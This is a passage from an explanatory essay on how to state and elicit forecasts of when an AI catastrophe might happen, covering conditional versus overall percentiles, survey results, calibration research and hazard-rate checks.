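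*G* rises to 100%, because it covers only the futures in which the catastrophe happens. *F* can therefore rise no higher than *p*, so it has no percentile above *p*. A forecaster who gives the catastrophe a 30% chance of ever happening can give a 10th percentile date but no median. A forecaster can give a 90th percentile date only if they are at least 90% sure that the catastrophe will happen.

If a percentile exists, it is the date when *G* reaches that percentile divided by *p*. With *p* at 30%, the 10th percentile is the date when *G* reaches one third. None of Christiano's four outcomes can have a median date, since the most likely has a probability of 46%. Deaths without a takeover, at 9%, can't have a 10th percentile either. Deaths from a takeover, at 11%, have a 10th percentile, but only when *G* reaches 91%, close to the last date he thinks they could happen.

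People easily mistake a median of *G*, which assumes the event happens, for a median of *F*, the overall chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel for the chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year if this happens. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A heading in the report gives 2050 as the experts' median forecast for AGI and leaves out the condition, though the text below states it correctly. The overall chance by 2050 is only 40% (80% × 50%). It reaches 50% when *G* reaches 62.5%, in about 2057, roughly seven years later than the heading's date. This is approximate because it treats the median answers as if they came from one person.

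The less likely an event is, the more misleading it is to treat its conditional median date as the date by which it has a 50% chance of happening. For an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the experts' median year was 2035, if such an event happens. With a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, the overall chance by 2035 is only half of that, or 31%.

Surveys often obscure the possibility that an event never happens, but Müller and Bostrom let respondents tick "never". Two people ticked it for the 10% date, seven for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. The increase makes sense, because someone who gives high-level machine intelligence a 70% chance of ever existing can name the first two dates but not the third. Grace and colleagues instead fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers about future capabilities, which assumes that the probability eventually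 reaches 100%. This may be harmless for a capability that nearly everyone expects eventually, but it would be badly wrong for a catastrophe that a forecaster considers 5% likely, because it would treat the catastrophe as certain to happen at some point.

### A worked example

Lifland's forecast is detailed enough to work out the dates. He gave it in an online thread he started to ask how people thought the risk depended on when AGI arrives. He put the risk lower if AGI arrives later, because there would be more time to train researchers and solve technical problems. The last two columns of the table follow from his numbers if we assume, for simplicity, that any catastrophe happens as soon as AGI arrives.

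| AGI arrives | Chance of AGI in this period | Risk if it arrives then | Chance of catastrophe in this period | Chance of catastrophe by the end of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% | 5.45% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% | 20.85% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 33.35% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% | 50.45% |

The 10th percentile is at about the start of 2033. The chance is 5.45% at the start of 2030 and rises by 1.54 percentage points a year until 2040, so it reaches 10% in about three years. The total probability is only 50.45%, so there is no 90th percentile, and the curve doesn't reach the median until nearly all the probability after 2060 has been counted, which could be centuries from now. If Lifland had put the risk after 2060 at 43% instead of 45%, the total would have been 49.7% and there would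 have been no median.

The dates are very different if we count only the futures in which a catastrophe happens. The median is then 2047, when the curve reaches about 25.2%, half of the total 50.45%. The same method gives a 10th percentile in mid-2029. The 90th percentile is after 2060, but the forecast doesn't contain enough information to date it.

Lifland's median for AGI was about 2050, three years later than the conditional median for a catastrophe. The conditional median is earlier, even if AGI causes the catastrophe, because he considered early AGI more dangerous. AGI therefore tends to arrive sooner in the futures that end in catastrophe than in the others.

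The assumption that catastrophe immediately follows AGI is too simple. When a reader asked about it, Lifland replied that he wasn't confident the first misaligned AGI would be able to cause a catastrophe. If the delay were always five years, the 10th percentile would move to 2038 and the conditional median to 2052, but the total would stay at 50.45%. That total doesn't independently support his original guess of about 50%, because he derived the detailed numbers from the same intuitions. His views on timing have also changed a lot, and by 2025 his median for very powerful AI was 2031.

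Most of the other people who answered the thread gave a lower risk for AGI after 2060 than for AGI before 2025. The answers varied widely, from 3% to 99% for the early date and from 2% to 63% for the late one.

Someone with Lifland's 2022 views could have published them as "a 50% chance that AI ever causes an existential catastrophe; if it does, a 10% chance that it happens by mid-2029 and a 50% chance by 2047". This takes one more number than a plain forecast, but it keeps readers from thinking he saw a 50% chance of catastrophe by 2047.

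### Leaders in AI safety and the missing median

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people working on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed those who planned to attend. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. The median respondent gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median respondent put a 50% chance on AGI by 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

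These answers can't be combined into a forecast of disaster in 2033. Someone who gives a 25% chance before 2100 has no median date this century, and has a later one only if they expect a lot of further risk after 2100. Nine of the 59 gave 70% or more, so each of them has a median date before 2100, but those dates are unknown because the survey had no question about the timing of the catastrophe.

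A rough estimate of the 10th percentile date requires several assumptions. The median answer for the year with a 25% chance of AGI was 2030. Suppose a respondent gave all three median answers, thought AGI was equally dangerous whenever it came, and expected any catastrophe to follow immediately. Their chance of catastrophe would be about 6% by 2030 and 12.5% by 2033, which puts the 10th percentile in about 2032. Despite that early date, they would still think the catastrophe will probably never happen.

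The real respondents don't fit these assumptions well. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, though the relationship was weak. The question about extinction and disempowerment did not mention AI as the cause, and one respondent was thinking mostly of the wider effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses. Respondents also understood disempowerment in different ways. One would not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another asked how much control most people have over their lives now.

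The answers don't represent expert opinion in general either. A commenter on the results pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to make a career of AI safety, so the sample probably leans towards early dates as well as high risks. Even a representative sample would not have produced a catastrophe date from these questions. To get one, the organizers would have had to name AI as the cause and ask each person when the catastrophe is likely to happen, if it does.

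## Asking yourself for the three dates

Anyone can spend about twenty minutes estimating when an AI catastrophe is likely to happen, if one does. An elicitation is a procedure for turning a person's beliefs into probabilities or percentiles. Decision analysts usually run one as an interview, so that they can challenge the expert's first answers. Someone working alone has to challenge their own, and most of the steps below are meant to help with that.

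1. Write down the event and the conditions (two minutes). If the event may never happen, write down the chance that it ever does, and suppose from here on that it will.
2. List four or five ways it could happen very early, and as many ways it could happen very late (five minutes). Include some that seem unlikely.
3. Choose the 10th percentile date with only the early list in view, then the 90th percentile date with only the late list in view (four minutes). Leave the median for later, so that it can't act as an anchor, a starting number that pulls other answers towards it.
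4. Test both dates against a draw with known odds (three minutes). Imagine a bag of ten balls, one of them red. If the event seems more likely to come before the 10th percentile date than you are to draw the red ball, move the date earlier. If it seems less likely, move the date later. Then compare the red ball with the chance that the event comes after the 90th percentile date, and move that date later if the event seems more likely, or earlier if it seems less likely.
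5. Find the year that splits the range between the two dates into equally likely halves (three minutes). Each half holds 40% of the probability and 10% lies beyond each end, so this year is the median.
6. Suppose the event came well before the early date, and write a sentence explaining how. Do the same for a year well after the late date (two minutes).
7. If an explanation came easily, move that date outward, then check the median again (one minute).

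Practitioners often word the comparison in step 4 as a bet. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory (Dstl), has interviewers ask experts where they would put a dividing line so that they would be equally happy to bet £10 on either side. This works badly for an AI catastrophe, because the winner may be dead or have no use for the money. Someone could prefer to bet on the red ball for that reason alone, so it is better to ask which outcome is more likely.

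### A worked example

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster gives the event "AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years" a 20% chance of ever happening. The early list includes a company losing control of an AI that automates its research, and terrorists using a model to design a pathogen. The late list includes a treaty that holds AI back for decades and then collapses, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems that goes wrong generations later.

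The forecaster first writes 2032 for the early date and 2060 for the late one. A catastrophe before 2032 seems more likely than drawing the red ball, so the forecaster moves the early date to 2030. A catastrophe after 2060 also seems more likely than drawing the red ball, so the late date moves to 2075. For the median, the forecaster tries 2050, finds a catastrophe more likely before it than after it, and settles on 2042. A catastrophe in 2110 is then easy to explain, since the treaty on the late list could last that long, so the forecaster moves the late date again, to 2095.

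If the catastrophe ever happens, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates are 2030, 2042 and 2095. The forecaster should publish the 20% chance that it ever happens along with these dates, since the overall chance by 2042 is only 10%.

### How narrow people make their ranges

The procedure spends most of its time on the outer dates because people tend to put them too close together. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa documented this in early studies that they published in 1982. They asked people to estimate ten uncertain quantities, such as total US egg production, as Block and Harper (1991) describe in *Overconfidence in Estimation*. Ranges that should have missed the truth 2% of the time missed it about 40% of the time. After feedback, people still missed about a fifth of the answers on a second set of questions. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*,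 quote the plea that Alpert and Raiffa made to their subjects: "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (Fractiles are percentiles.)

The wording of the question makes a large difference. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) compared two ways of asking for an 80% range. When people named the whole range at once, it contained the true value 39% of the time. When they separately named a number with a 90% chance of being too low and another with a 90% chance of being too high, the range contained the true value 57% of the time, still well short of 80%. An essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, which disputes the usual reading of such results, points out that the two questions should produce the same range. Someone who names a range may be trying to be informative as well as safe, so the narrow range may partly reflect how they understood the request.

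Finance chiefs of American companies have made forecasts closer to the three-date kind. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analysed more than 13,300 of their forecasts of stock market returns, collected over ten years. Each finance chief gave a 10th percentile return, which they thought the market had a one in ten chance of falling below, and a 90th percentile return, which they thought it had a one in ten chance of beating. Well-calibrated ranges would contain the actual return 80% of the time, but these contained it only 36% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges would have to be about 2.7 times as wide to reach 80%. The 36% figure is less exact than the number of forecasts suggests, because thousands of people were forecasting the same few years of returns and tended to be right or wrong together.

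In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) followed individual finance chiefs over 12 years of the same survey. Their forecasts were about right on average, but their ranges were far too narrow. After a return fell outside someone's range, their next range tended to be wider, but still too narrow. People who forecast an AI catastrophe get less feedback than this.

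Recent experiments show the same fault. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (2024), participants gave ranges they were supposed to be 90% sure of, but only 30% to 35% of the ranges contained the true answer. The researchers had some participants break the question into parts and others consider why their first answer might be wrong. Neither method changed that rate much.

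One explanation is that people judge the spread of possible values from the few examples that come to mind. Hansson, Juslin and Winman propose in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* that people treat this small sample as if it represented everything that could happen. If *n* scenarios are independent random draws from all the possibilities, the chance that the true outcome falls between the earliest and the latest is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). That chance is 60% with four scenarios and 80% with nine. The chance would be lower for nine scenarios from the same few articles, because they are not independent. This is why Step 2 calls for eight to ten scenarios and a deliberate search for extreme ones.

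### Which steps have evidence behind them

The experiments give mixed support for choosing the outer dates separately. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, asked 103 Pittsburgh residents to forecast the high temperature a month ahead. The residents' 90% ranges contained the actual temperature 74% of the time, whether they named the range in one go or named its two ends separately. The improvement that Soll and Klayman found is a good reason to separate the questions, but it can't be counted on.

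Choosing the outer dates before the median is mostly custom. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) tested the order in three experiments with 550 people. The questions asked for percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Half the participants gave their best guess before the range and half after. The order had no significant effect on the width of the ranges or on how often they contained the true answer. Best guesses were slightly more accurate when they came last, but the difference was significant in only one of nine tests. Earlier research was divided. Block and Harper had found that writing down a best guess first made people less overprecise, the opposite of what the anchoring argument predicts. A forecaster who already has a median in mind therefore needn't worry that it has spoiled the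 outer dates.

The red ball and the equally likely halves also come from practitioners. They turn a percentage into a comparison, which many people find easier, and they can expose a date that doesn't match its stated probability, but they can't show that the underlying belief is wrong. For example, someone who has never considered that a long treaty could delay a catastrophe will prefer to bet on the red ball rather than on a catastrophe after 2060.

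The evidence that it helps to explain outcomes outside your range is weaker than the technique's popularity suggests. Haran and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment in which people chose between two answers and became less confident when they had to consider evidence against their choice. Ranges may be harder to change. Welsh, Lee and Begg (2008), in *More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE)*, showed students numbers well outside their ranges and said that earlier participants had given them. The students could then revise their ranges, but on average their final ranges were hardly wider than those from a plain question. Seeing a number is different from explaining how it could be right, so step 6 could still help. It takes only two minutes, and in the worked example it moved the late date by 20 years.

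It is sensible to ask for the 10th and 90th percentiles rather than more extreme ones. Dstl's guide warns that people struggle with the far ends of a distribution because unlikely events don't come readily to mind. With little time for each expert, *Health Opportunity Costs* used 80% ranges because these usually show less overconfidence. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were too wide. But 80% ranges can still be far too narrow, as the finance chiefs' were.

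### Choosing the range first and its probability afterwards

Some people find it hard to think of a date with exactly a 10% chance. The four-step method lets them choose a range without a fixed probability. They give the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value and a best guess, then say how confident they are that the range holds the truth. The analyst stretches or shrinks the range to the level needed. If *L* is the low value, *U* the high value, *B* the best guess and *C* the stated confidence, the ends of the 80% range are

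*B* − (*B* − *L*) × 80%/*C* and *B* + (*U* − *B*) × 80%/*C*.

*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested the method on 79 experts in three studies. Epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Their 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, with a margin of error from about 60% to 77%. The figure for finance chiefs was 36%, but the questions were too different for a fair comparison. In two of the studies, the four steps did better than asking directly for a range at a set confidence level, though the gain could have been anywhere from almost nothing to a large improvement.

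Mandel and colleagues used nearly the same method with members of the public, whose 80% ranges contained the true value 62% to 67% of the time. All the participants rated their own ranges, so we can't tell from the experiments how much the rating helped. The results still suggest that people using the method will tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

The stretching formula can also give an early date that has already passed. Suppose that at the start of 2027 someone gives 2029, 2040 and 2070, and is 60% sure that the true date falls between the first and last. The formula multiplies the distances from 2040 by 80/60, which moves the late date to 2080 and the early date to 2025. It is better to work with the waiting times, which are 2, 13 and 43 years, and stretch the ratios of the first and last to the middle one. Raising each ratio to the power 80/60 gives an early date of 13 × (2/13)^1.33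 ≈ 1.1 years and a late date of 13 × (43/13)^1.33 ≈ 64 years, or early 2028 and early 2091. This keeps the early date in the future and makes the late date later than the formula does, but nobody has tested it on forecasts of this kind. Either result is safest used as a reason to reconsider the dates.

No formula is likely to do the whole job. In a postscript to *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron writes that overconfident ranges are a psychological problem. He expects no mathematical fix to work consistently, but thinks that some psychological techniques might help a lot. (He says he doesn't know the research well.)

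### Placing chips in bins

Another approach is to fix the periods and ask how much probability belongs in each. In the roulette method, the forecaster divides the possible outcomes into bins and distributes a set number of chips among them. Dstl's guide recommends 10 to 20 chips. With 20, each chip stands for a 5% probability.

The forecaster in the worked example might place them like this, assuming that the catastrophe happens:

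| Period | Chips | Probability by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2029 | 2 | 10% |
| 2030s | 7 | 45% |
| 2040s | 4 | 65% |
| 2050 to 2074 | 3 | 80% |
| 2075 to 2099 | 2 | 90% |
| 2100 or later | 2 | 100% |

The 10th percentile is the start of 2030, the median is the middle of 2042, and the 90th percentile is the start of 2100. These dates are close to those from the main procedure, but real forecasters often get different dates when they start from years instead of probabilities.

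This method suits people who think in scenarios or want to see the shape of the whole forecast. It can include a bin for "never", although 20 chips are then too few for an unlikely event. Someone who gives the catastrophe a 20% chance of ever happening would put 16 chips on "never" and have four left for the dates. It is easier to state the 20% separately and then spread all 20 chips over the dates, assuming the catastrophe happens.

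Haran and colleagues developed a computer version called SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates). It divides the full range of possible values into bins, and people give each bin a probability until the total is 100%. The program then builds a 90% range from the most likely bins. In the Pittsburgh experiment, these ranges contained the true temperature 88% of the time, close to the intended 90%, compared with 74% for the ordinary methods. In a second experiment, 116 people forecast the temperature in Washington, DC. The SPIES ranges fell short of 90% there, containing the true temperature 74% of the time, compared with 29% for ranges that people named directly.

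In Washington, the width of the final ranges depended on how much of the scale the screen showed and how many bins divided it. Unlike temperatures, the date of an AI catastrophe has no familiar limits. If the last bin is "after 2060", people may assume that later dates hardly matter, but if there is a bin for every century to 3000, they may put some probability in each.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the gains came partly from such invitations. People may give a bin a few per cent because it is there, even if they think the outcome is impossible. To test whether filling in bins makes people less confident, they asked participants to predict football results or other people's preferences. Some participants filled in bins, and then all of them answered the same questions about their confidence in their prediction.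 One study also offered a choice between a sure 20 cents and a chance to win 40 cents if the prediction was good. Across ten studies, filling in the bins sometimes had no effect but usually increased confidence, apparently because it reinforced what people already believed. Hu and Simmons had expected it to reduce confidence.

Both results could be right, since SPIES may produce wider and more accurate ranges while leaving people surer of their best guess. A forecaster who only wants three dates can benefit from the ranges, but feeling confident afterwards isn't evidence that the dates are good.

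### Finding the dates by comparison

If even the outer dates feel arbitrary, the forecaster can use bisection, which starts with the median. The forecaster then picks the year that splits the period before the median into two equally likely parts, which is the 25th percentile, and does the same for the period after the median to get the 75th. Dstl's guide recommends checking that all four periods seem equally likely, then fitting a curve and considering whether its extremes look reasonable.

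Bisection only requires judging even chances, so it suits someone who has no feel for a one-in-ten chance. But the 10th and 90th percentiles then come from the fitted curve, and two curves that agree in the middle can differ by decades at the late end. The forecaster should use the red ball to test the resulting dates.

To avoid confusing experts, the guide's own version tells interviewers to ask for the most likely value and use it as the median. This does little harm if the possible values spread evenly on both sides, but in a lopsided forecast of dates it would usually put the median too early. The correct questions can also confuse people at first. When Dstl tried bisection on four analysts, who estimated the road distance between two English football stadiums, the analysts initially struggled to understand what the lower and upper quartiles (the 25th and 75th percentiles) meant.

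In More-Or-Less Elicitation, or MOLE, people see pairs of numbers and say which is closer to the truth and how sure they are, so they never have to name a value themselves. For dates, a pair might be 2035 and 2055. The midpoint is 2045, so someone certain that 2035 is closer rules out every year after 2045. Someone who is 75% sure gives three times as much weight to the years before 2045 as to the years after it. After several random pairs, a computer adds up the weights and fits a curve to them.

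Welsh and colleagues tested MOLE on 36 students, who estimated the number of circles in displays of 100 to 300. When the students named ranges directly, they were more than 70% confident on average, but the ranges contained the true number less than 30% of the time. The range left after ten MOLE comparisons contained it 90.6% of the time. This comparison is biased in MOLE's favor, because its final range included everything the students had not ruled out and so should have contained the true number every time. But MOLE also improved the students' best estimates, which rose and fell with the true number, while estimates from the other methods barely did.

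Some of this improvement may not carry over to dates. The MOLE students spent longer looking at each display, which gave them more chance to judge the number well, but a forecaster who answers ten questions about 2035 and 2055 sees no new evidence about AI. The program also chose all its numbers between 0 and 400, which kept estimates from going far wrong, but the date of a catastrophe has no such upper limit. MOLE suits people who can compare dates but struggle to name one, if they have software to do the calculations and patience for the repetition.

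### Practising on questions with known answers

None of these methods measures how wrong a forecaster's own ranges tend to be. The risk analyst Roger Cooke measured this by asking experts questions from their own field whose answers he could find. In one study, seven experts gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the number of tracked objects that entered orbit in each of 26 years. Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, later used the answers to correct the experts' other forecasts. For one expert, 18 of the 26 true values fell outside the 90% ranges, when two or three would be expected. This expert's medians also tended to be much too high. For the following year, the correction changed the expert's percentiles from 572, 712 and 865 objects to a 5th percentile of 2, a median of 335 and a 95th percentile of 1,490, a range about five times as wide.

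A forecaster can try a small test by writing 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for ten questions and counting how many true answers fall between the 10th and 90th. *Expert Status and Performance* (2011) used a similarly short test, giving experts five to ten factual questions relevant to their expertise. Ten questions can expose severe overprecision but usually miss mild cases. If someone's 80% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time, the chance of five or fewer hits out of ten is only about 3%, so that result is a clear warning. The chance rises to 62% if the true hit rate is 50%, but only to 19% if it is 68%, as for Speirs-Bridge's experts, so most people with that milder overprecision would pass.

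Another problem with correcting one's own forecasts is that a forecaster who plans to double every range may start writing narrower ones. Clemen and Lichtendahl quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who warned that if an expert suspects you of adjusting their judgments, "you and he may well be on the escalator to perdition." After a bad test result, repeating steps 2 and 6 is better than applying a fixed multiplier.

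Any such correction assumes that the test questions resemble the real one. Clemen and Lichtendahl's expert answered 26 questions about objects entering orbit before the correction was applied to one more. There is no comparable set of past AI catastrophes. Resolved forecasts about AI products or test scores are closer than quiz questions about eggs, but skill at such short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. The hit rates from these experiments therefore give good reason to suspect that a quick first range is too narrow, but we can't use them to work out how much to widen the dates of a catastrophe.

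Mark Burgman, who helped develop the four-step method, advises against relying on individuals. In *Risk and expert judgment* (2026), he recommends asking diverse, independent people and having them discuss what the question means. A forecaster with only twenty minutes can still ask a friend to choose dates before seeing the forecaster's. If the friend's dates are very different, they may point to a possibility missing from the forecaster's lists.

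People often forget to allow for being wrong about how the world works. Soll and colleagues asked 594 people to spread probability over bins for things such as the commuting time of a random worker in a named city. They put too much probability in the bins they favoured, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average. When some of them learned the true median for the city, their answers became more accurate but no narrower. On average, people had a fair idea of how much commuting times vary within a city, but didn't widen their answers to allow for not knowing the city well.

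Forecasts about AI depend even more on knowledge that nobody has. Suppose that on a forecaster's favourite account of AI progress, the catastrophe has a 90% chance of coming by 2055 if it comes at all, while on a friend's account the chance is only 30%. If the forecaster thinks their own account is 60% likely to be right and the friend's 40%, the chance by 2055 is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%, which makes 2055 the 66th percentile rather than the 90th. The 90th percentile must be a later date, when the chance on the friend's account has reached at least 75%. That holds even if the chance on the favourite account is 100% by then, since 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 75% = 90%.

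## Checking what the three dates imply

A few minutes of arithmetic can show what else the three dates imply. The simplest check is whether the probability rises with time. When Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), they had to discard the answers of 12 people, about 4% of those who made a forecast, because their probabilities didn't rise. Dates that pass this check can still imply things the forecaster doesn't believe.

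### The risk per year

The hazard rate is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Let *S*₁ be the chance that the event has not happened by the first of two dates, and *S*₂ the chance that it has not happened by the second. If the rate stays constant between them, then

hazard rate = ln(*S*₁/*S*₂) ÷ (years between the dates),

where ln is the natural logarithm. In Skade's forecast for the sun, *S* starts at 100% in March 2025 and is down to 90% after three years, so the rate for that period is ln(1/0.9) ÷ 3, or about 3.5% a year. The table gives the rates for three of his forecasts. (They are slightly higher than the chance for a full year, which is 6.3% when the rate is 6.5%.)

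| Skade's forecast | Up to the 10% date | From the 10% to the 50% date | From the 50% to the 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sun starts to "get eaten" (3, 12 and 37 years) | 3.5% | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| AI better at mathematical research (2, 7.5 and 28 years) | 5.3% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| Dyson sphere capability, from October 2025 (1, 3.3 and 18 years) | 10.5% | 25.6% | 10.9% |

The hazard rate for the sun barely changes over time. Its cumulative curve flattens after 2037 only because there are fewer futures left in which the event is still to come. Accepting these dates therefore means accepting that if the sun is untouched in 2055, that year will be about as dangerous as 2030.

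Does the forecaster believe that? Someone who expects AI to keep getting more powerful, without matching progress in controlling it, should expect the rate to climb. The rate can also fall without the world becoming safer. Suppose a forecaster thinks two worlds are equally likely, a fast one where the rate is 20% a year and a slow one where it is 2%. The forecaster's overall rate starts at 11%. After ten years without a catastrophe, the forecaster should be about 86% sure of living in the slow world, which lowers the overall rate to about 4.6%.

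Skade's flat rate for the sun could be a balance between these effects or an accident of the numbers he picked. In his later forecast, by contrast, the rate more than doubles after the first year and then falls by more than half after early 2029. That would suit someone who thinks current methods will either succeed soon or stall. He didn't discuss the rates in either post.

A forecaster who disagrees with the distribution these dates imply can work backwards to better dates. For example, halving the hazard rate after the median would require moving the 90% date from 37 years away to about 61.

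If the catastrophe may never happen, the calculation has to use the overall chances, not the conditional ones. The forecaster in the earlier example gave a 20% chance that AI ever kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year span and, if it does, dates of 2030, 2042 and 2095. The overall chances by those dates are 2%, 10% and 18%. The hazard rate is then about 0.7% a year until 2042 and under 0.2% a year from then to 2095. Using the conditional dates alone would give rates of 3% to 5% a year, far higher than this forecaster believes.

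### What three dates leave open

Skade put 10% on the first three years, but his dates don't determine how much of that falls in the first year. It could be anything from zero to 10%. To get a single figure, a reader has to choose a probability curve that fits the dates, and reasonable curves give different figures.

| How the reader fills in the sun forecast | Chance in the first year | 90% date |
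|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate between the dates | 3.5% | 37 years, as stated |
| Gamma curve through the 10% and 50% dates | about 2% | about 31.5 years |
| Lognormal curve through the 10% and 50% dates | about 1% | 48 years |

Lognormal and gamma curves are two standard families of lopsided curve. In a lognormal curve, the ratio of the 90% date to the median equals the ratio of the median to the 10% date, with each date measured in years from now. Skade's median is four times as far away as his 10% date, so the curve puts the 90% date four times as far away as the median. A gamma curve through the same two dates has a much shorter late tail. Neither curve matches his 90% date, and the chances they give for the first year differ by a factor of two.

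The three dates constrain the late end just as loosely. If the hazard rate after 2037 continues indefinitely, the chance that the sun is still untouched after 100 years is about 0.2%. A lognormal curve through the 50% and 90% dates gives 0.8%. If Skade thinks there is an 8% chance that the sun is never touched, the figure is at least 8%, even though his three dates would be the same.

So it is a mistake to infer a first-year risk from someone's three dates and quote it as their view. A forecaster who has to make a decision about the coming year should estimate that year's risk directly.

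Elaborate models also have trouble estimating the tails. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project updated its model of AI progress. Even the most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up AI progress to at least 1.7 times its historical rate by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then estimated that the speedup at Anthropic had reached 1.7 times, based on a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. An event with a 4% chance can still happen, but the group took this one as a sign that something was wrong with the model, and within days it moved its forecasts earlier.

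### Asking the question the other way round

A three-date forecast answers a fixed-probability question, in which the forecaster is given a probability and estimates the year when the chance that a catastrophe has happened will reach it. In a fixed-year question, the forecaster is given a year and estimates the probability of a catastrophe by then. Both answers describe the same cumulative probability curve, so they should match if the forecaster is consistent.

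AI researchers' answers to the two wordings don't match. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the survey of 2,778 researchers described earlier, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half of the respondents to each wording. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The table shows the medians for two events: machines becoming able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and machines becoming able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

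| Event | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within a given number of years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| Every occupation | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

When asked about tasks, people who named years put a 50% chance at 20 years. People who named probabilities gave only a 30% chance at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. Grace and colleagues found almost the same ratio after fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging, with a 50% chance at 17 years for those who named years and 34 for those who named probabilities.

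The effect also appears when the question is about one job rather than all human work. One group of researchers estimated the chance that AI could replace retail salespeople by 2043, and their median answer was 50%. The other group gave the date by which they thought the chance would reach 50%. About 85% of their dates were 2043 or earlier, and most were considerably earlier. Zhang and colleagues also found the effect in their 2019 survey, where the fixed-probability wording shortened people's timelines by 57%.

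Nobody has established the cause, but the wording of each question may influence the answer. Asking for the year by which the event has a 90% chance of happening suggests that it will almost certainly happen, and that a sensible person can say when. Asking for the chance that it happens within ten years makes it easy to answer zero.

Nobody knows which wording is more accurate, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, and they give the two equal weight. Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI has since moved faster than most experts expected. That slightly favours the wording with the earlier dates, but 18 months of progress is a poor test of forecasts that run for decades. Even if the later date was too late on average, the earlier one isn't necessarily more accurate.

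AI Impacts, the research project that runs the survey, explains in its *FAQ* that each respondent saw only one of the wordings throughout, to reduce confusion. So none of them had to reconcile two conflicting answers of their own, but a person working alone can answer more than one wording and reconcile the results.

For the forecaster with conditional dates of 2030, 2042 and 2095, a constant hazard rate between the dates implies a chance of about 30% by 2035, if the catastrophe ever happens. Before calculating this, the forecaster should write down an answer to the question "If it ever happens, how likely is it to have happened by 2035?", ideally a day after choosing the dates, so that they are less fresh. If the answer is 15%, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

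The forecaster can then look for why the two answers differ. Perhaps the 10% date came from a vivid story about a company losing control of its AI, and the 15% from a general feeling that big changes take a while. If neither seems better founded, the forecaster can weight them equally, as the survey does. That puts the chance by 2035 at about 22%, and the dates should move later to match. Nobody has tested whether this improves forecasts of an AI catastrophe, but it keeps the result from depending entirely on which question came first.

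### All tasks and all occupations

The survey's other gap is even larger. In the usual analysis, the 50% date is 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, 69 years later. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 survey, and it was 104 years in the 2022 survey. Among people who named years, the raw medians in the table above are already 50 years apart, so the gap isn't a product of the analysis.

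This is strange because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Under both definitions, respondents also had to judge whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents answered others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some people may also have pictured physical work only when they read about occupations, or considered adoption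 despite instructions not to.

If respondents feared a disruption to science, the two groups answered different questions and both could be right. But if the list of jobs changed their minds, their 50% date depends on what they happened to be thinking about just before they answered. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that experts disagree.

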